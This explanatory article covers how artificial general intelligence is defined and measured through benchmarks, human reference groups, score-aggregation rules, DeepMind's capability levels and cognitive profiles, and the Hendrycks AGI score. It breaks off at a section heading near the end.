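# Defining artificial general intelligence by benchmarks: thresholds, human comparisons and disputes

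## What AGI means and what a measurable definition must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level mental ability. Unlike a program that only plays chess or translates, an AGI would cope with most of the mental work that people do, including work its makers had not prepared it for. Beyond that, researchers, companies and forecasters disagree on which people an AGI has to match, on which tasks, and with what score. Superintelligence is a separate idea, an intellect beyond the best human minds, though official American usage now blurs the terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports a September order for agencies to write "superintelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence".

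The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Either milestone might be called "AGI", so two people must agree on a definition before they can tell whether they disagree about AI or only about what the term means. The review also reports that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions do not explain all of the disagreement.

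### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. Gubrud did not require consciousness. The paper is undated, but the usual date of 1997 is consistent with its citations of works from 1996 and 1997.

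Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and a second group came up with the same term independently. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011) dates this to "2002 or so", when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explains in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (MIRI, 2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel saw two drawbacks in the alternative, "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", is a poor name for a program that beats chess champions, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned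 of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) named the field and loosely described its goal as building systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. They preferred their term to "human-level intelligence" because people are good at some things and bad at others, and a machine need not resemble them. They therefore doubted that anyone could define a human level that applied to AI in general. Most later attempts to measure AGI have nevertheless used humans as the standard of comparison.

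Companies took up the term over the following decade. According to an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, faltered on stage in August 2010 before naming AGI as the thing to build. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has admitted to having no one-sentence definition. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite both and conclude that definitions mainly suit the finances of whoever offers them. That may well be true of some definitions, but it does not make them wrong. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares them to a safety standard that a firm writes for itself, which could be sound but which outsiders still have good reason to check.

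### Generality and performance

The phrase "general intelligence" covers both generality, the number of kinds of task a system can do at all, and performance, how well it does them. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance because it multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but it has almost no generality because it can only do arithmetic. An early chatbot running on a language model had much more generality, since it would attempt a poem, a recipe, a tax question or a broken computer program, but it did most of these tasks badly.

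Whether AGI already exists can depend on how much weight each quantity gets. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI arrived with the first large language models. The argument is that predicting the next word of a text takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody trained it for. This conclusion is reasonable if generality is the only criterion. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies did, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Bach's criterion is how efficiently a system learns, so the two could agree about everything that current models do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes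 much of the confusion over this question to people switching definitions without saying so.

No system can be completely general. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a mathematical reason: no algorithm can solve every case of certain problems, such as the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Restricting the set of problems can make it possible to solve them all, but calling a system a universal problem solver then means only that it can solve the problems in that set, so a definition of AGI must specify the tasks.

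Older proposals for measuring machine intelligence each chose a concrete test. Alan Turing's imitation game (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person can tell which is which. Nils Nilsson's employment test (2005) measures the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Scientific American, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*), a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. All three leave much unspecified. Turing's judge may ask anything, so the tasks vary with the judge. Nilsson's test requires someone to decide what counts as acceptable work, and a robot designed for kitchens might pass the coffee test while failing at nearly everything else. AGI Society's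 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists several more tests and finds that none is generally accepted.

### Four choices behind every definition

Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Majumdar adds that there is no agreed way to add different abilities together. In Majumdar's notation, the claim AGI(*A*) about a system *A* is meaningful only when written as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* the weight of each task, *Π* the measure of performance and *B* a budget of resources. Without these, the claim is undefined rather than false. AGI Society notes that when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition,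 a test or a threshold score for counting as AGI.

The reference group is the set of people a model is compared with. They might be average adults, university students, licensed professionals or the best in a field. A score that beats nineteen out of twenty adults at reading a contract may be poor for a lawyer. Testers give a sample of the group the same tasks as the model and record the sample's score as the human baseline. They can then express the model's result as a percentile, the share of the group that it equals or beats. Majumdar objects that "human" names no fixed comparator, since people differ in schooling, culture and the tools available to them. The objection applies to comparisons with an unspecified "human". It has less force when testers describe their sample, though even then the baseline shows only how the model compares with people like those in the sample.

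Tasks usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any benchmark covers a small part of what people do, and its designers choose which part and how much each piece counts. Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how much they cover. Some measure answers to exam questions, others paid work or the speed of learning something new. Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems amount to AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for today's models. The families disagree because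 they measure different things, so the disagreement does not depend on newer evidence.

Test conditions include time, cost, tools such as web search or a calculator, and how much help a person may give. Many of these conditions depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. With a threshold of 90%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model passed. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one remedy, a leaderboard that runs every system through a common harness and takes cost into account. That makes scores comparable, although a system that works best in a different harness may look weaker than it is.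 A definition must also specify the test conditions for the human sample, because people without a search engine are a poor comparison for a model that has one.

What remains is the rule for combining scores, and here a small example does more than a general description.

### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a model attempts ten equally weighted tasks, and its scores are ranked against those of ordinary adults. It scores at the 95th percentile on eight tasks and at the 10th on the other two. Researchers call a profile like this, far above people on some tasks and far below them on others, jagged. The model's average percentile is (8 × 95 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 78, its median is 95, and its lowest is 10.

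| Rule | Result | Threshold at the 50th percentile | Threshold at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 78 | Pass | Fail |
| Median | 95 | Pass | Pass |
| Weakest score | 10 | Fail | Fail |

The model is the same in every row. Changing the reference group would matter just as much. Compared with specialists in each field, the same answers might reach only the 40th percentile on the eight strong tasks. If the model also ranked no higher than before on the weak tasks, it would fail in every cell of the table.

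Each rule suits some purposes. An average lets high scores offset low ones, which makes sense if a person can take over the two weak tasks. If the scores are percentiles, though, an average of 78 understates the model's rank. Few people do as well as the model on eight tasks out of ten, so it would beat more than 78% of adults on their own averages. The median can stay high despite severe weaknesses, since this model could score zero on four tasks and keep its median of 95. Using the weakest score makes sense when failing one task means failing the whole job. For example, a worker who cannot remember yesterday's instructions will fail however well they write.

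But most adults would also fail the weakest-score rule, even though the definition is modeled on them. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024) would reach the 50th percentile on all ten. The real share would be higher, though never more than about half, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this pattern to a "g factor" of general intelligence. Supporters of such a definition would need either a lower threshold or a reason for holding machines to a stricter standard.

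Majumdar's "tail-robust" rule falls between using the average score and using the weakest. It tolerates failure on a stated share of tasks, *δ*, and reports the highest score that the system reaches on all the rest. With *δ* at 20%, the invented model gets 95 because its two bad tasks, which together carry 20% of the weight, fit inside the allowance, but with *δ* at 19% it gets 10. Keeping *δ* at 20% and raising the two tasks' combined weight to 21% also lowers the score to 10, while the average falls only from 78 to about 77. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can take away a system's claim to AGI. A benchmark pass close to such a sudden drop therefore deserves little trust until someone has tried slightly different weights.

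### How benchmarks wear out

Even a definition that settles all four choices needs a test that stays informative, and most tests do not stay informative for long. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher, and ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, warns against reading saturation as proof of AGI. That caution is sensible because a full score shows only that a model has mastered these tasks under these conditions. Whether the tasks represent general intelligence is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

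Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than the reasoning testers wanted to measure, and they can't tell which from the score alone. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence of contamination across widely used tests, and recommend keeping some questions secret under strict access controls, replacing questions every month, or generating new ones while the test is running. New questions make it harder to keep a threshold fixed, because they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Testers have to measure the human baseline again, or show that the difficulty has not changed, before they can say that a model has crossed the same threshold.

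## Google DeepMind's capability levels and cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Legg co-founded, has proposed two ways of measuring progress towards AGI. The first, from 2023, assigns systems to levels by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. The second, from March 2026, scores a system on ten mental abilities relative to a broad sample of adults. Legg co-wrote both and also has his own definition, which is stricter about which tasks a system may fail.

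### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should cover mental tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps companies from using it. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even when those are harder to score. The last two principles are to rate generality and performance separately and to describe the path to AGI as a series of stages, as engineers do with levels of driving automation. Based on these two principles, the framework is a grid with performance down the side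 and generality across the top.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive comments | None yet |
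| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

From Level 2 upwards, the framework compares a model with adults who have the skill in question. A model's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Levels of AGI" doesn't always follow this rule. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model's pictures are better than most people can draw, whereas the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. The paper describes its placement of examples as approximate and says that a firm classification would need a standard benchmark, which it does not provide.

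Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of September 2023 at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. They judged the chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. A revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but left these placements unchanged, so the table does not cover the models of 2026.

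Different definitions of AGI fit different levels. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI corresponds to Level 1, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4. According to "Levels of AGI", Level 2, Competent AGI, best matches most other definitions. Because general levels 1 to 4 all have "AGI" in their names, a claim that AGI has arrived needs to specify the level. Otherwise it could refer to anything from a 2023 chatbot to a system that outperforms 99% of professionals.

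A general system earns a level by reaching the required percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open which tasks belong in the set, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high, which is stricter than the ordinary sense of "most", but probably below 100%, because individual people are uneven too. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 80 of them. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but remains an Emerging AGI if the required share is 90%.

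The grid has only two values for generality, narrow and general. Lassiter and Bent report that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The criticism seems right. The grid has six levels of performance but no category for a system that is neither narrow nor fully general, such as one that handles every kind of office work but cannot learn a card game.

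### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate how much a system does without a person on a separate scale from how well it performs. At Level 0, people work without AI. Over the next five levels, AI serves as a tool that a person fully controls, a consultant that does substantial work when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads while people guide it or do parts of the job, and finally an agent that acts on its own.

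Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't require them. "Levels of AGI" predicted that Competent AGI would be enough for collaboration and that full autonomy would probably need Exceptional AGI or better. Even then, people may want less autonomy. For example, someone taking a driving test needs a car that doesn't drive itself, however good self-driving cars have become.

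OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI. A system that matched the best professionals but only answered questions would not qualify under the charter, but on DeepMind's grid it could be an Exceptional AGI that people use as a consultant. Rating capability and autonomy separately has a practical advantage, because a company can change a product's autonomy by altering its permissions, and it would be odd if that changed whether the product counted as AGI.

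### Ten abilities and a human sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) address the lack of a benchmark in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Nobody can list every task that people do, so the researchers start from the abilities that psychologists and neuroscientists think underlie those tasks. They name eight basic abilities and two composite ones, which draw on several of the others.

| Ability | What it covers |
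|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, such as controlling a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching |
| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
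| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting other people and responding suitably |

Each ability includes narrower ones. Memory, for instance, covers remembering facts about the world, particular past events, practised skills, and things to do later. The list describes what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so a model that keeps its notes in a database may still score well on memory.

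Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks, with several for each ability in varied formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. The tasks should be kept private ("held out") to prevent contamination, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school. The aim is to include a wide range of people who have the knowledge and skills that usually develop only with adulthood and education. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten abilities. These percentages make up the system's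 cognitive profile.

Tools complicate the middle stage. The paper favors testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use it as a whole. But a system that looks up a historical date on the web shows that it can search, not that it can remember. Giving the human sample a search engine too makes the comparison fair, although the task still doesn't measure memory. The paper leaves this to be decided test by test.

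Google DeepMind's researchers set no official pass mark for AGI, but they say that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten abilities cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This amounts to applying the weakest-score rule to whole abilities. Within an ability, the simplest scoring method they mention combines the task results, so a strong result on one memory task can make up for a poor one on another.

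A system above the sample's median on all ten abilities would, in their words, match the capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This holds for each ability separately, but the people the system outscores on reasoning may not be the people it outscores on social cognition. By the arithmetic behind the weakest-score rule, a system exactly at the median on all ten might equal or outscore anywhere from about one person in a thousand to half of them on every ability at once. The problem almost disappears at the 99th percentile on all ten, because at most 1% of people can outscore the system on any one ability. At most 10% can therefore outscore it on at least one, so it equals or outscores at least nine people in ten on all ten abilities.

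### From skilled adults to representative adults

Between 2023 and 2026 the reference group changed from adults who have the relevant skill to adults in general. The two groups are almost the same for things nearly everyone can do, such as following a conversation, but differ greatly for specialised skills. If a share *s* of adults have a skill, and a model beats everyone without it and a share *p* of those with it, the model beats a share (1 − *s*) + *s* × *p* of all adults. The table uses this formula to convert two of the 2023 thresholds.

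| Adults who have the skill | 50th percentile of skilled adults is, among all adults, | 90th percentile of skilled adults is, among all adults, |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | the 50th | the 90th |
| 50% | the 75th | the 95th |
| 5% | the 97.5th | the 99.5th |

Suppose 5% of adults can program. A model that beats only a fifth of programmers is well short of Competent on the 2023 scale, yet it beats 96% of adults. When fewer than half of adults have a skill, the median adult can't do the task at all, so a model that does it even badly beats the median.

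This matters less when tasks need little specialist knowledge, as tests of attention or planning often do. It matters most for knowledge of fields such as law, medicine and programming, which the cognitive framework includes under memory. A high percentile there is weak evidence that a model could replace a lawyer. Burnell and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and recommend testing a system separately on the actual work before deploying it.

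However, the newer framework is not easier overall. A Competent AGI may fall short on some tasks as long as it manages most of them, whereas in a cognitive profile a single ability below the median counts as a significant weakness. A model with excellent professional skills but a poor ability to learn could do well on the capability levels and badly on the profile, and a model with modest but even abilities could do the reverse.

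### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Legg explained his terms to the mathematician Hannah Fry in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. Minimal AGI is a system that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Legg chose this bar because a system below it would fail at things we expect of people. A much higher bar would exclude many people we regard as having general intelligence.

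Full AGI covers everything that human minds can do, including inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Legg separates this from typical human ability because a system could reach the typical level without its makers having discovered what exceptional achievement requires. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. Legg has tried several times to define it and found a serious problem with each definition.

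In December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and said that existing systems had not reached it. He said they spoke far more languages than any person but were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as people must when they start a job. They also had trouble reasoning about what they saw. A person judging whether a distant blue car is larger than a nearby red one allows for perspective, but the models often did not. Newer models have since replaced those systems, so his examples are better evidence of what he counts as a failure than of what current models can do.

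Legg's test for minimal AGI has two phases. A system first takes a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how people typically perform. If it fails any of them, it doesn't meet the definition. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may examine the system's inner workings and try whatever it likes. If it finds no such task, Legg would call the system an AGI for practical purposes.

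This is stricter than the "most tasks" of the 2023 paper. In Majumdar's notation, the allowance for failure, *δ*, is zero. Taken literally, this may be too strict. A system that had a 99.9% chance of getting each of 3,000 independent tasks right would have only about a 5% chance of getting them all right, and no person would be likely to pass either. The scoring of each task therefore has to tolerate some errors, for example by letting the system try several times.

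The search phase has the advantage of not needing percentiles. The team needs only one task that nearly everyone agrees people can do, and a clear failure at it. In less obvious cases, however, whether people can "typically" do a task is a matter of judgement, and if the search finds no such failure, how convincing that result is depends on the team that carried it out.

### What researchers have built since

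In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a DeepMind contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It sought new tests for the five abilities in DeepMind's framework that existing tests covered least well: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and results were due on 1 June.

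Turn Bench, which won a category prize for executive functions, is one such test. One of its two creators describes it in the blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one set of games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources directly and building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days of one game on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building. The other set is a simplified battle between teams of creatures whose strengths against one another are hidden. Some models found a winning match-up and then wasted turns confirming that the alternatives were worse.

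Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial. That is good evidence that some models were failing at something easy for people, which is the kind of failure Legg's search team would look for, but it is not a basis for a percentile. The post also notes that a model's score depends partly on how the instructions are worded, and that researchers have decades of evidence linking tests of human ability to success at work but very little for language models.

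Another entry made no comparison with people. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning test in which models assign employees to shifts and an optimisation program calculates the best possible answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an average of 84.2 out of 100, but fell from a perfect score on the smallest schedules to 53.8 on the largest, which had up to 3,360 slots. The computed optimum makes the scoring exact and shows where planning breaks down, but it doesn't show whether a person would score above or below 53.8. Most people working by hand would probably do very badly on a schedule of that size.

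One of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The piece also relays complaints from the forum Hacker News that an AI had evidently written another winning entry, but it offers no evidence beyond the forum's reaction. Even if the complaints are correct, they bear more on how carefully the judges read than on whether that entry's test works, which depends on its tasks and human data.

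None of these entries is a cognitive profile, and as of early December 2026 DeepMind does not appear to have published one for a real model. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues printed describe hypothetical systems. The nearest equivalents come from other researchers, who use their own methods. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) profiles several real systems on eight dimensions. Two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, and nearly all the systems were strong in factual memory, language and social cognition and weak in planning, practical reasoning and tracking objects that are out of sight. The paper uses its own scale of capability, so the results cannot be read as shares of a human population.

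### Percentiles need people

Every percentile in both frameworks depends on a distribution of human scores for the task, and for most tasks nobody has collected one. Where researchers have tested people, the samples are often small. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 language models, none newer than 2025, with 36 people (twelve engineers, twelve doctoral students and twelve high-school students) on tests of metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. The engineers averaged 66.7, the doctoral students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7.

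A lead of 0.1 over the average of twelve engineers is too small to be meaningful. Samples of this size also can't support percentiles. A model that beat six people out of twelve might, at the usual 95% confidence, lie anywhere from about the 21st to the 79th percentile of the population they came from. Beating all twelve would show only that it was probably above the 78th. To support a claim to the 99th percentile, a model would have to beat every one of about 300 randomly chosen people. Each of the 36 participants needed up to five hours for 153 questions, so 300 people would need up to 1,500 hours for one modest set of tests. The total would be higher on the 2023 ladder, because translators, accountants and programmers each require a separate sample. No sample can establish Level 5, which requires a system to outperform every human.

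Researchers cannot collect a distribution of human scores for some tasks. Li and colleagues left two of their fifteen functions out of the human test because the questions made sense only for a machine. One example is whether a model's answers reflect that it cannot rely on personal charm and beauty to persuade someone.

Reusing data from old psychology experiments is cheaper than collecting new data. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used such data to compare people with 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 13 classic tasks. One was the "n-back" task, in which a person watches a sequence and responds when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Like people, the models were more easily fooled by near-matches than by control items, but they raised far more false alarms on ordinary items than people did. The comparison is looser than the one DeepMind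 asks for, because the models did text versions of tasks that people had done in their original form.

Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the mental ability each is supposed to measure, and found that these groups predicted models' scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. Larger samples would not solve this problem. Categories that psychologists developed for people may therefore not fit the abilities of language models. The study doesn't refute DeepMind's cognitive framework, because it used different groupings from DeepMind's ten and did not include the strongest commercial models. But DeepMind would have to show that its attention tasks, for example, draw on a common ability in models before a single score for "attention" could be trusted.

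DeepMind's researchers concede most of this. Morris and colleagues deliberately did not offer a benchmark. They called for a "living" one, to which testers keep adding tasks, and said that the share of tasks a system must pass was an open research question. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including the AGI score of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people, and their own protocol includes a stage for collecting them. They want every result to include an estimate of its uncertainty, warn that even a representative sample will miss some of what people can do, and say that they are working with academics on private tests.

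This is a fair answer as a research plan, and testing one broad sample of people on all the tasks is much cheaper than recruiting skilled adults for each. But the plan does not yet supply the data, and a living benchmark adds to the work because each new task needs human scores before it can count towards a percentile. For now, an expert who calls a model a "Competent AGI" is estimating where it would fall in distributions of human scores that researchers mostly have not measured.

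## The AGI score: matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities

Five months before DeepMind published its cognitive profiles, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, proposed a way to measure AGI that doesn't need a new human sample for every task. The group set a pass mark for each task, often taken from an existing exam or psychological test, and an assessor decides whether a model has reached it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both "cognitive versatility" (breadth) and "proficiency" (depth). Its AGI score combines these two quantities, which DeepMind's levels keep separate. The score runs from 0% to 100%, and 100% signifies AGI.

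The score covers mental abilities that educated people commonly have. It leaves out physical skill, professional know-how and the combined knowledge of all educated people. A high score therefore doesn't mean a model will replace workers, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory relies mainly on factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and infer that each group draws on a common ability. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems in the middle, and narrow ones such as remembering pairs of unrelated items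 at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The AGI score omits some of the broad ones, including smell, touch and movement.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without using this literature. CHC theory gave Hendrycks and colleagues many existing tests to draw on, because nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it. The theory also settled the list of abilities before anyone had scored a model. Aguilera Briones counts this in the definition's favour, since a developer can't drop an ability after seeing that its model lacks it.

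Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points. Burnell and colleagues later chose a different ten for DeepMind, including attention and metacognition but not mathematics or speed as separate abilities.

| Ability | Examples of what an assessor checks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
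| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally; generating a picture | 0 | 4 |
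| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; comparing two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and moving a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

### How an assessor awards points

The definition specifies tasks but not a fixed set of questions. Each ability is divided into smaller ones worth one to six points, and the rules for earning those points vary. Science, for example, is worth two points, based on the Advanced Placement exams that American secondary-school students take in university-level subjects. A model earns one point for a top grade in physics, chemistry or biology, and both points for top grades in any two of them.

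Four points depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles. A model that ranks below the 50th percentile of people gets no points, one between the 50th and 90th gets one point, and one at the 90th or above gets two. The assessor scores the model this way twice, once with the puzzles shown as pictures and once with them described in words. A single point for "adaptation" depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The model gets the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

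Where public benchmarks exist, a good result is usually necessary but not enough. For example, a model needs more than 85% on IntPhys 2, which tests whether it can tell if a video is physically possible, before it can get full marks for perception. Assessors should also reword questions or write similar ones, in case the model has seen the originals in training. This makes the score harder to inflate than one from a fixed benchmark, but also more dependent on the assessor's judgment.

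### What GPT-5 lacked

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version in the comparison could not process images or sound. Mathematics and reading and writing together added another ten, and reasoning added seven.

Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked, ten were for memory storage, seven for speed, and six each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision. These figures are a poor guide to how hard each gap is to close. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all of them, including speed. Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition. They report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that weak vision accounts for some of the missing reasoning points.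 They also report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o a year earlier and a human average of 88.9%.

Memory storage is the exception, and GPT-5 earned no points on any part of it. The model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, stay fixed after training, so one conversation doesn't change the model used in the next. To test memory storage, an assessor might teach the model a cipher, introduce several fictional people, show it a film, or ask it to sign off emails in a certain way. After 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the assessor opens a new session, switches off external tools and checks what the model remembers. Khoja and Hiscott think a fix will take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, though not a complete change of approach.

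### When a workaround counts as memory

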